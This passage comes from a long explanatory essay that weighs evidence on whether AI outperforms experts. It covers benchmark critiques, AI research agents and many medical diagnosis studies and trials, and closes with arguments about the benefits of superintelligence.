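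The tasks are also tidier than ordinary work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences: a program scores every task, no task involves other agents, and few tasks punish mistakes. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks models can complete inside those companies are far shorter than the benchmark suggests, and that the gap between forecasts and real work is growing.

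This gap matters most in AI research, on which Good's intelligence explosion depends. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, one question per agent. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and further computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for a leading conference. On a scale from 1 to 6, one paper got a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

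The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of the eleven colleagues who gave predictions beforehand expected them to get stuck in errors. They went wrong in deciding what to do. One agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both abandoned their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests, and both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. When AI reviewers repeatedly told them that the papers were not good enough, the agents added caveats instead of starting again.

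Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and the researchers disclose that some of them were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But the agents' own AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human graders, so prejudice is an unlikely explanation. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way.

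Models can help with research long before they can do it alone. From August to October 2026, METR examined internal data at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Staff told METR they still used the models mainly as assistants. The public can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

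### When people have to grade the answers

All these comparisons need some way to tell a better answer from a worse one. Manheim imagines testing chess programs by having grandmasters grade their moves. In 1970 this would have worked well, because the grandmasters were much better than the programs and could spot their mistakes. By the late 1990s it would have started to fail, because grandmasters would sometimes have marked down moves that won the game.

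Winning chess games against people shows that a machine plays better than they do. When a task has no winner and is scored against human experts' answers, a system that always agrees with the experts gets full marks, and a system that is better than the experts loses marks wherever it disagrees with them. The score can therefore fall as the system improves. Disagreement with the experts doesn't show that a particular system is superhuman, though, because the test can't distinguish a better answer from an ordinary mistake.

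Some tasks can still be scored when machines outperform people. People can check mathematical proofs they could never have found. Hackenburg and colleagues counted changes of mind and pennies given, so no judge had to decide which argument was better. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* recommends optimisation problems, such as making a program run faster, where a model's score can keep rising after it passes the human score. AtCoder's heuristic division used such problems, so Dębiak could at least guess how large the machine's lead was.

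In medicine, too, later outcomes can show that an AI was right and doctors were wrong, but this takes time. Manheim imagines an AI that finds a cancer on a scan in which no doctor can see one. If doctors' readings are the answer key, the AI is marked wrong. A visible tumour a year later could prove it right, but only if somebody goes back and checks.

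## Diagnosis from written case records

Written case records avoid this problem because the patient's own doctors have already found out what was wrong. Researchers can remove the diagnosis, give the rest of the record to a model and to other doctors, and count how often each gets it right. Two such studies appeared in *Science* in 2026, one on models from OpenAI and one on a system from Microsoft. They are the main support for the brother's claim that AI already diagnoses better than doctors. In both, the AI did better than the doctors, but how much better depends heavily on which doctors took the test and what they could look up.

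### OpenAI's o1 models on published cases

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, ran six experiments with OpenAI's o1 models, which date from late 2024. The hardest cases came from a long-running series in the New England Journal of Medicine where experts work through a real patient's illness. Researchers have tested diagnostic software on this series since the 1950s.

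The model o1-preview read 143 of these cases and wrote a differential diagnosis for each, which is a list of conditions that could explain the patient's illness. The correct diagnosis was somewhere on the list in 78.3% of cases and at the top in 52%. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an earlier preprint that had not been peer reviewed, describes a patient infected with *Erysipelothrix rhusiopathiae*, a bacterium that people usually catch from animals. The model listed anthrax first and the correct diagnosis third, but the list still scored five out of five because the grading scale gives full marks to any list that contains the exact diagnosis. A correct diagnosis in third place is nearly as useful as one in first place to a doctor who wants a reminder of what to consider, but much less useful to someone at home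 with a chatbot and no doctor.

Some of the cases may have been in the model's training data, so it could have remembered answers instead of working them out. To check, Brodeur and colleagues compared its results on cases from before and after October 2023, when that data ends. It listed the right diagnosis in 79.8% of the older cases and 73.5% of the newer ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the percentages imply that only about 34 cases were new, so the check could have missed a moderate amount of memorising. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, thinks such contamination is unlikely but impossible to rule out completely, according to his comments in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*.

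### Scores from earlier studies

The journal version's abstract mentions a baseline of "hundreds of physicians", but most of their scores came from earlier studies. Brodeur and colleagues gave the model the same cases and compared its results with the earlier ones. In the table below, attending physicians are fully trained doctors and residents are doctors still in specialist training.

| Task | Number of cases | o1-preview | Doctors without AI |
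|---|---|---|---|
| Writing up clinical reasoning | 20, each in four stages | Perfect score on 78 of 80 write-ups | Attending physicians 28 of 80; residents 16 of 72 |
| Deciding how to manage a patient | 5 | Median score 89% | Median score 34% |
| "Landmark" diagnostic cases | 6 | Median score 97% | Median score 74% |

Judging by its write-up scores, the model explains its reasoning very thoroughly. For a patient, it probably matters more that the list includes every condition that would be dangerous to miss. The model included a median of 92% of these conditions, not significantly more than the doctors or GPT-4, an older OpenAI model.

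The lead is largest, at 55 points, on the management cases, which ask what to do next for a patient. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, by a critic who writes as allenlimd, argues that this gap "cannot be cleanly attributed to model superiority over physicians". One possible reason is that scoring guides of this kind give points for relevant items, which favours the longest relevant list, and a model can write a very long one in seconds. The AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments had the same advantage, and lost its lead over the debaters without it.

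The landmark cases come from a 1994 study of diagnostic software. Nobody has released them publicly, so the model is very unlikely to have memorised them. After adjusting for differences between cases and between people, Brodeur and colleagues estimated the model's lead over doctors with ordinary reference material at 20.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 40.9. Because the interval includes zero, the lead is not statistically significant by the usual standard. However, the result was very close to significant, and six cases are too few to show either that the model was better or that the doctors were as good.

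Another experiment gave o1-preview five questions that 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants had answered in an earlier study. The task was to estimate how likely a disease was before a test and again after the result. Overall, o1-preview did about as well as GPT-4, and the clinicians' estimates varied much more widely than either model's. On one question, about reduced blood flow to the heart, o1-preview was substantially better than both GPT-4 and the clinicians at using the test result.

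### Emergency patients and blind grading

The sixth experiment is the most informative because it used the records of real patients and new answers from doctors. Brodeur and colleagues randomly chose 80 patients who had come to the emergency room of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston during a two-week period and then been admitted to the hospital. The preprint reports results for 79 of them and the journal version for 76, with slightly different percentages.

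For each patient, the researchers collected the notes available at three points: when a nurse first assessed the patient (triage), after the emergency doctor's examination, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. The o1 model and two attending physicians each read these notes and suggested up to five diagnoses. A program then put all the lists in the same format and spelled out abbreviations, so that their style would not reveal who had written them. Two other physicians scored the lists against the final diagnosis, which they had established from the whole medical record, including follow-up visits. When asked whether each list came from a person or a machine, one of them answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%.

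| Share of patients with an exact or very close diagnosis on the list | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

Across 76 patients, the model led the better physician by nine patients at triage and two at admission. Brodeur and colleagues found significant differences at the first two points but not at the third. The model's lead was therefore largest when the least information was available, which is also when a second opinion is most useful.

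The two physicians compared with the model specialized in internal medicine, not emergency medicine, and had never met the patients they read about. By the later stages, the notes also included the treating doctors' reasoning about the diagnosis. The model and both physicians had this help, so the comparison is fair. But the model's 81.6% at admission partly reflects the work of the people who examined the patients, and nobody knows how well it would have done without that work.

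Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield told the Science Media Centre that the paper has no analysis of where or for whom the model fails. The model's mistakes could be concentrated among elderly patients or people who don't speak English, for example. Brodeur and colleagues themselves call the emergency test a proof of concept. Emergency doctors mostly have to decide who needs help first, what to do immediately and where to send the patient, and they can often do this before anyone knows the exact diagnosis.

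Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) gives a simpler impression. The patients were real, but the model only read about them, and no patient's care depended on its answer. The journal version of the study rightly dropped "superhuman" from the preprint's title and abstract. Two internists can't represent every doctor, so the result supports "expert-level" at most.

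### How Microsoft's test reveals a case

In all six experiments, the model worked from information that other people had decided to collect. Choosing what to ask and which tests to order is a large part of diagnosis, and a system could be good at reading a finished record without being good at making these choices. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft AI, introduced a test that includes them, made by turning each of 304 cases from the same New England Journal series into an interactive exercise.

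The player, who can be a doctor or a model, starts with two or three sentences about a patient. In one case, the player learns only that a 29-year-old woman is in hospital with a sore throat, plus swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, and that antibiotics have not helped. At each turn the player can ask questions, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis.

A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals only what the player asks for. It will say whether the woman has travelled recently, but it refuses requests that are too vague, and it gives the result of a scan only after the player orders that scan. Players often order tests that the patient's real doctors never ran. At first the Gatekeeper replied that these results were not available, which revealed that the player was on the wrong track, so Nori and colleagues had it invent plausible results that fitted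 the rest of the case. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its replies flagged eight as possible problems and concluded that none had given away the diagnosis.

Another language model, the Judge, compares the player's answer with the published diagnosis on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would then be largely the same. The Judge ran on OpenAI's o3, which also produced Microsoft's best results in the preprint, but there is little sign that it favoured o3's answers. Microsoft's physicians regraded a sample of answers from the machine and from doctors, and mostly agreed with the Judge. When they disagreed, they usually thought the Judge had been too strict.

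The test also estimates the cost of each investigation. It counts a round of questions as one $300 doctor's visit and prices every medical test at what an American health system charged in 2023.

### The simulated panel

Microsoft's own player is MAI-DxO (Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator). It has one general model, rather than a specialized medical one, play five doctors who discuss the case. "Dr. Hypothesis" keeps a ranked list of the three most likely conditions and updates their probabilities after every finding. "Dr. Test-Chooser" picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between these conditions, while "Dr. Challenger" looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. "Dr. Stewardship" objects to expensive tests when a cheaper one would do, and "Dr. Checklist" catches errors such as the name of a test that doesn't exist. The panel then agrees on its next move, and the discussion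 starts again when the Gatekeeper replies.

One case shows how the panel's discussion can help. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 settled on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and gave the wrong diagnosis after spending $3,431. When the same model played the panel, Dr. Hypothesis suggested in the first round that the patient might have been exposed to something toxic in the hospital. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests, and the patient admitted drinking it. A blood test confirmed the diagnosis, bringing the total cost to $795.

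### How the choice of doctors changes the gap

For the preprint, Microsoft recruited 21 doctors in the United States and Britain with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They averaged 19.9%, and the best of them scored 41%. The panel running on o3, with no limit on spending, scored 81.9%.

But the doctors had to work without search engines or any other outside help. Nori and colleagues had good reason to forbid it, since the original cases are online and a search might have led straight to the answer, but no doctor with a baffling patient works without it. For the *Science* version, Microsoft let the doctors use reference material and added 325 emergency cases from a hospital database. The new results below come from IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*.

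| Version and cases | Could the doctors look things up? | MAI-DxO | Generalist doctors | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, New England Journal cases | No | 81.9% | 19.9% | 62 |
| *Science*, New England Journal cases | Yes | 83.2% | 36.1% | 47 |
| *Science*, emergency cases | Yes | 80.3% | 46.8% | 34 |

The machine's score barely changed between the first two rows, while the doctors' score nearly doubled. Reference material is the obvious explanation, though probably not the only one. The preprint's doctors attempted only the 56 most recent cases, while the machine's score covers all 304, and the two versions also used different models. The gap is narrower again for the emergency cases, which are presumably closer to a hospital's everyday work than cases a journal published for their difficulty. Even the smallest gap is large and would be hard to explain away entirely.

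The machine also ordered cheaper tests in the *Science* study, costing between a third and a half as much as the doctors' tests by Microsoft's estimate. VirasoroVirtual's *La IA de Microsoft acertó el 83% de casos médicos complejos* (2026) wrongly describes these estimated test costs as the cost of running the AI, which Nori and colleagues put at about 15 cents per case.

GPT-5 was nearly as accurate without the panel. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that with only a short prompt, it got 78.9% of the New England Journal cases right, at about $8,400 per case. The panel added about four points and cut the cost by about $3,000. It helped a weaker model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, much more, raising its score from 46.4% to nearly 69%. Qubit's *Sokkal pontosabban diagnosztizál bonyolult eseteket a Microsoft AI-rendszere, mint a háziorvosok* (2026)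 concludes that most of the improvement comes from progress in the underlying models. These are general models, not built specifically for medicine, which matters for any proposal to build only narrow systems.

GPT-5.5, a newer model, is a partial exception. VirasoroVirtual reports that it scored only 72% on the hard cases by itself, worse than GPT-5, but almost 87% with the panel. On the emergency cases, it scored about 85% with or without the panel, according to Inc. Russia. Newer models evidently don't always diagnose better by themselves, though good instructions sometimes compensate.

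### Specialists and "medical superintelligence"

A patient with an illness unusual enough to appear in the New England Journal of Medicine would rarely depend on one generalist. A family doctor who suspected an unusual cancer would refer the patient to an oncologist, who might then consult a pathologist and a radiologist. Microsoft did not test specialists or teams. Nori and colleagues write that it is unrealistic to expect any single doctor to master the full range of these cases, and ask whether AI should be compared with an individual doctor or a whole hospital team.

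The omission matters more because Microsoft itself uses the phrase "medical superintelligence". It appears in the titles of two Microsoft AI publications, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (June 2025), which presented the preprint's results, and *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), which came out on the same day as the *Science* paper. VirasoroVirtual reports that the company defines it as the ability to surpass the best human health systems in reasoning and coordination throughout a patient's care. The study tested only diagnosis, and it compared the machine with generalists working alone rather than with a health system. Suleyman called the result a step towards medical superintelligence, which is reasonable as long as readers don't take it to mean that medical superintelligence has been achieved.

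### Settling on a diagnosis too early

Rao and colleagues tested language models on clinical reasoning in 2026 and reached a less favourable conclusion. Their paper, *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, in JAMA Network Open, found that the models settle on one diagnosis too early when uncertain evidence leaves several possible. They concluded that such models are not ready to make clinical decisions on their own, according to a summary by M3 Global Research, a company that surveys doctors.

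Microsoft's results show the same weakness. Nori and colleagues reviewed cases on which o3 and the panel disagreed, and found that o3 by itself often seemed to stick to its first impression, as it did with the hand sanitiser. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had a similar habit. Doctors also stick to first impressions, so this finding doesn't cancel the models' lead over them, but it does mean that a model's confidence is a poor guide to whether it has considered the alternatives. The panel's built-in critic may partly correct this, though it made no clear difference on the emergency cases.

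### What "beats doctors" means

The brother is right about a fairly specific comparison. When a current frontier model and a generalist working alone both diagnose seriously ill patients from written records, the model will probably name the correct diagnosis more often. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) carefully describes the Microsoft result as a comparison with "general physicians" on "complex medical cases". People tend to drop both qualifications when they repeat the claim.

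How much the absence of specialists from the published comparison matters depends on whom the machine would replace, as with Morris and colleagues' self-driving car. At a large teaching hospital, the alternative is a team of specialists, and nobody has shown that the machine diagnoses better than they do. In a remote clinic, the alternative may be one generalist or a wait of several months, so the published comparison is close to the right one. Specialists also have the advantage of knowing roughly what kind of illness to expect, because someone else has already chosen the referral. A model that is reasonably good at every specialty could be most valuable before that choice, even if each specialist did better in their own field.

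"Diagnose" also has a narrow meaning in these studies. Real patients may be frightened, forget a symptom or lie about drinking, and someone has to notice. The Gatekeeper does none of this, and it describes what an examination found in clear medical language. In a commentary that *Science* published with Brodeur and colleagues' paper, Hopkins and Cornelisse wrote that "passing examinations is not the same as being a doctor".

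The biggest gap in the evidence is probably the rate of false alarms. Every patient in the New England Journal cases had an illness worth writing about, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system finds a disease in someone who is well. Brodeur and colleagues' emergency patients were all ill enough for the hospital to admit them. In general practice, most headaches have no serious cause. Suppose that one patient in a thousand has a rare disease, and that a system detects every case but also wrongly suspects the disease in 5% of everyone else. It would raise about fifty false alarms for each real case, and many of those people would have scans or biopsies they didn't need. Such a system could correctly diagnose every case of the disease in a medical journal and still do more harm than good in a family doctor's office.

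## Diagnosis with real patients and working clinicians

The brother also assumes that people have benefited from AI that outperforms them, which high scores on written cases can't show. A model helps a patient only if somebody gives it the right information and somebody acts on its answer. Researchers have tested models in working clinics, where benefits have been much harder to find than in the written cases.

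### AMIE in a Boston clinic

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a chatbot that interviews patients about their symptoms and suggests what might be wrong. It runs on Gemini 2.5, a general model, without extra medical training. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tried it with real patients at a primary care practice in Boston, as described in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports that the results appeared in The Lancet, and Libnanews' *AMIE* gives the date as October 8, 2026. Peter Brodeur also led the study of OpenAI's o1 models.

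One hundred adults chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent appointment they had booked. AMIE chose questions to fill gaps in the information it had, summarised the answers so that the patient could correct them, and then offered possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. Neither of the *Science* studies had a model question a real patient.

A physician watched every chat live and could stop it if, for example, the patient seemed to be in danger or very upset. None of the physicians had to. In the preprint, Brodeur and colleagues mention three occasions when the physician stepped in to clarify or correct something, including one when AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming. TechTarget, covering the Lancet version, counts one hallucination (a false or invented statement) and five clinical clarifications.

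These are good results for a supervised chatbot used by patients whom the clinic's staff had already judged not to need emergency care. But a hundred chats are too few to rule out rare, serious errors. If AMIE made a dangerous mistake in 1% of chats, there would still be more than a one-in-three chance of seeing none in a hundred.

Ninety-eight of the patients kept their appointments. Eight weeks later, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's suggestions worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the medical records. That diagnosis was among AMIE's first seven suggestions in 88 cases (90%), among the first three in 73, and at the top in only 55, so it would be misleading to call AMIE 90% accurate.

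AMIE's list may also have influenced some of the diagnoses it was scored against, which could have inflated its score. In 52 cases no test confirmed the diagnosis, so the final answer depended on a clinician's judgement. That clinician was usually the doctor who saw the patient, and who had received AMIE's list before the appointment. AMIE scored somewhat higher on these cases, although they may have been easier, and it still did well on the 46 cases that a test had confirmed.

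Evaluators who didn't know which plans came from AMIE found no significant difference between AMIE and the doctors in the quality of their diagnoses, or in how safe and appropriate their plans were. The doctors' plans were more practical and more cost-effective. Google's own account, *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026), notes that AMIE could not examine patients or see their medical records. The doctors could do both, and many had also read AMIE's interview. Because the doctors had AMIE's help, the comparison can't show how either would have done without the other.

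The study's biggest limitation is that it had a single arm. Every patient used AMIE, so nobody knows how the same appointments would have gone without it. In the 44 cases where a doctor reported having read the interview, doctors called it helpful in 75% of responses and said in 57% that it had probably or definitely changed what they did. Those changes weren't necessarily improvements. One doctor reported that a patient had apparently become more anxious after AMIE listed lymphoma, a blood cancer, as a possibility.

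In February 2026, Google announced a planned study with Included Health, an American healthcare provider, that would have a comparison group (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026, *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*). The study was subject to approval by an ethics board, and Google does not appear to have published any results yet.

### Actors and simulated visits

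Much of the stronger evidence for medical chatbots comes from tests with people pretending to be ill. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Liévin et al., *Nature*, 2026) used trained actors to test whether AMIE could care for a patient over several visits, which involves adjusting treatment as well as diagnosing the disease. According to Omnicuris, a medical education site, AMIE performed at least as well as primary care physicians, including on difficult questions about medication.

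Actors playing patients can describe symptoms clearly because they work from a script, but real patients may have booked the appointment for a different reason from the one they gave. Two people had to leave the Boston study because their real concern, which emerged during the chat, was one the study excluded.

Even with simulated patients, the results are mixed once a system has to use sound and video. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's "AI co-clinician" beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests* describes 120 simulated video appointments in which doctors played the patients. The AI could correct a patient's inhaler technique and guide patients through a shoulder examination. Experienced doctors still did better overall, particularly at noticing critical warning signs and conducting physical examinations. A good average score would not make up for missing a warning sign, which is one of the worst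 mistakes a doctor can make.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

Many people already consult chatbots about their health without involving a doctor. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* reports that 16% of American adults ask one for health advice at least monthly.

In a study published in 2026, Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 members of the public ten medical scenarios and asked them to decide what kind of care to seek, such as going to an emergency room or booking an appointment with a family doctor. Some participants could consult one of three language models, and a control group did without. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT*, which reviews the experiment, reports that the models did well when they worked through the scenarios alone. People who used the models chose the right kind of care no more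 often than the control group, and they were worse at identifying the relevant conditions.

The models evidently had the medical knowledge, but it didn't reach the people using them. According to *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT*, participants often left out information the model needed and had trouble using its suggestions. A doctor would have asked about the missing details. AMIE's designers gave it separate stages for taking a history and checking its understanding with the patient, which may be why it did better in Boston, but the two studies are too different to be sure. Bean and colleagues' participants were imagining an illness from a description, and someone with real chest pain might answer questions more carefully or much less calmly.

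### Doctors with a chatbot

In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through diagnostic cases, some with GPT-4 and some with only conventional reference material. GPT-4 did well by itself, but access to it did not significantly improve the physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though doctors should be better than laypeople at using it, since they know which details matter and can recognise a good answer.

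A later trial of GPT-4 was more encouraging. *Better Together*, a hospital press release (Mitchell, 2025), reports that doctors with access to a chatbot did better on several patient care tasks than doctors without one. The doctors with the chatbot also spent more time on each case, which may explain some of the benefit. A busy clinic might not have that extra time.

When an AI is better than a doctor at diagnosis, the two together will do at least as well as the AI alone only if the doctor can tell when to defer to it. A doctor who rejects the AI's correct answers as often as its wrong ones adds nothing, and one who accepts every answer no longer provides a check. AI may still help doctors, but Goh and colleagues' result means that nobody can predict how much from the AI's score.

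### AI Consult in Kenya

The largest tests in ordinary care come from Penda Health, a company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a year's supervised internship. An officer may see five or six patients an hour. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends an officer's notes to GPT-4o each time the officer finishes a section of the record, such as the symptoms or the diagnosis. A green tick means the model found no problem, and a yellow bell offers advice that the officer can ignore. A red warning blocks the screen until the officer acknowledges it.

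One of the officers, Vyonne Njeri, described a case to NPR (*This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians*, WEMU, 2026). A four-month-old boy had a fever and a stuffy nose, and she thought he had a cold. A yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate and prompted her to check his heart. She heard a whoosh through the stethoscope and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a congenital heart defect. Njeri said she would otherwise have sent him home.

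Staff from Penda and OpenAI compared officers with and without the tool across 39,849 visits. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report that officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, as judged by independent physicians who read the records. That is about one diagnostic error avoided every 18 visits. When the clinics later called patients, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

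A randomised trial followed in 2025, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. Their main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included deaths and symptoms that had not cleared up.

| Outcome | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) |
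| Death or hospital admission | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |
| Correct decision on antibiotics for patients with a fever | 61 of 145 (42%) | 79 of 170 (46%) |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. WEMU still reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the table shows slightly more failures with the tool. The 23% apparently comes from an odds ratio of 0.77, which Agweyu and colleagues calculated after adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers. The adjustment is reasonable because the two groups were spread very unevenly across the clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but less than 9% of those in the other group. If its patients were sicker than average, the raw percentages would make the tool look worse than it was.

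The adjusted figure is probably the better estimate, but it is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, which corresponds to a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Based on this trial, a small benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely.

The tool clearly improved the officers' notes. A panel of Kenyan family physicians read the records of 2,000 visits and more often judged the diagnosis and the treatment plan appropriate when the officer had used AI Consult. Because the tool works by criticising the record, the better ratings may reflect better medicine, better record-keeping or both. The tool also saved a little money, since antibiotics cost about 15 cents less per patient, after adjustment, and the model cost four cents.

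The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice completely in about 20% of these visits, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the officer's decision about whether to follow it was justified only 28% of the time. Some of this criticism may be unfair, because the officers had met the patients. But a lot of good advice still seems to have gone unused. GPT-4o is now an old model, and Penda chose it partly for its speed, but a more accurate model wouldn't solve the problem of unused advice.

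Penda may also have been a hard place to show an improvement because it already had regular audits and a strong quality programme. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the same tool could do more in clinics without these. According to the University of Birmingham's press release, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, nobody has established whether the findings apply to richer countries, where standards are already high.

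### Mammography

Breast screening offers better evidence that AI can improve care. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial, led by Kristina Lång of Lund University, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this procedure or to one that used AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for them to check.

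Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard procedure. The false alarm rate was almost the same, at about 1.5% with AI and 1.4% without, and the radiologists did 44% fewer readings.

Finding more cancers doesn't necessarily help patients. Some breast cancers grow too slowly to ever cause harm, and a woman who has one may have unnecessary surgery. The trial therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. If the extra cancers found with AI were all harmless, the rate of interval cancers should stay the same. It was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its goal of showing that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse.

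This result supports the brother better than either of the diagnosis papers in *Science*, because it comes from a randomised trial in a working health service that also tracked what happened to the women afterwards. The AI is a narrow system that reads mammograms, and a radiologist still looked at every scan, so the trial didn't test the AI alone. It shows that radiologists with AI can do as well as or better than pairs of radiologists, with less work.

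### Loss of skill

Regular help from AI might make doctors worse at working without it. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of experienced doctors at four colonoscopy centres in Poland. The centres had introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths on the screen, to help doctors find adenomas, which are bowel growths that can turn into cancer. The study compared colonoscopies done without the AI before and after the system arrived. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these patients in the three months before, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

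A fall of six percentage points is worrying because a missed adenoma can become a cancer. One explanation is that the doctors had got used to waiting for the machine to highlight something and were searching less carefully. But the study was observational and did not randomly assign patients to the earlier or later period. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors may have been busier. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of procedures, so reduced attention seems more likely than lost ability.

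Korom and colleagues may have seen the opposite effect in Kenya. The share of visits in which an officer's first draft set off a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study, which suggests that the officers were learning from the tool. They may have learned to practise better medicine, or just to fill in the fields that set off the alerts. AI Consult comments after the officer has written something down, while the colonoscopy system points to the growth as the doctor is looking. People may plausibly learn more from a correction than from being shown the answer, but neither study tested this.

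### What an outcome trial would have to measure

The most convincing trial of a diagnostic AI would count how many patients die, go to hospital or stay ill. In primary care this takes an enormous number of patients, because most people recover whatever the doctor does. A common rule of thumb for the number needed in each group is

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

Here $p$ is the average failure rate across the two groups and $d$ is the difference between them that the trial should be able to detect. A trial of this size has about an 80% chance of finding the difference if it is real. If a tool cuts treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.8%, then $p$ is 0.019, $d$ is 0.002 and $n$ is about 75,000, or 150,000 patients in all. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the Kenyan trial, gave WEMU a similar figure, about 139,000. Yet a benefit of this size would be worth having, because it would prevent two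 treatment failures per 1,000 patients at a cost of a few cents per patient.

Researchers can use fewer patients if they study one disease, as MASAI did, or people who are already seriously ill. Neither approach would settle whether a general model helps in a family doctor's office, where patients have everything from colds to heart defects. Agweyu and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows the best single outcome to measure there.

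A trial would also have to count the harm from false alarms. That harm and the benefits of an early diagnosis can both take months to appear, so 14 days of follow-up is probably too short.

The comparison group should get the care patients would otherwise have had, which in some places is none. If the AI is meant to work alongside doctors, the trial should also test periodically whether the doctors can still diagnose patients without it.

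## The case for building it, and how much risk it could justify

The modest benefits AI may bring to a clinic are worth having, but nobody would risk human extinction to get them. People who want to build superintelligence expect much larger gains. They argue that a shortage of intelligence holds back progress on disease, poverty and energy, that far smarter machines would relieve the shortage, and that the gains would outweigh the dangers.

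Evidence from science and medicine can test the claims about progress, but it can't show by itself that the gains outweigh the dangers. That also requires deciding how much a longer or richer life is worth compared with a chance of dying soon. Philosophers and economists have tried to calculate how much risk would be worth taking, and their answers range from none to a 97% chance that everyone dies.

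### A century of biology in ten years

*Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives one of the most detailed accounts of the benefits. He imagines a "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone on a task for weeks, and runs as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. This is close to superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

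Amodei then argues that extra intelligence adds little when something else is scarce, just as an air force with too few planes gains nothing from more pilots. He lists five limits. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, so experiments take time. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where brilliant physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are too chaotic to predict far ahead. People have laws, habits and rights that a well-behaved AI would respect. Finally, the laws of physics limit everything, including how many transistors can fit on a chip.

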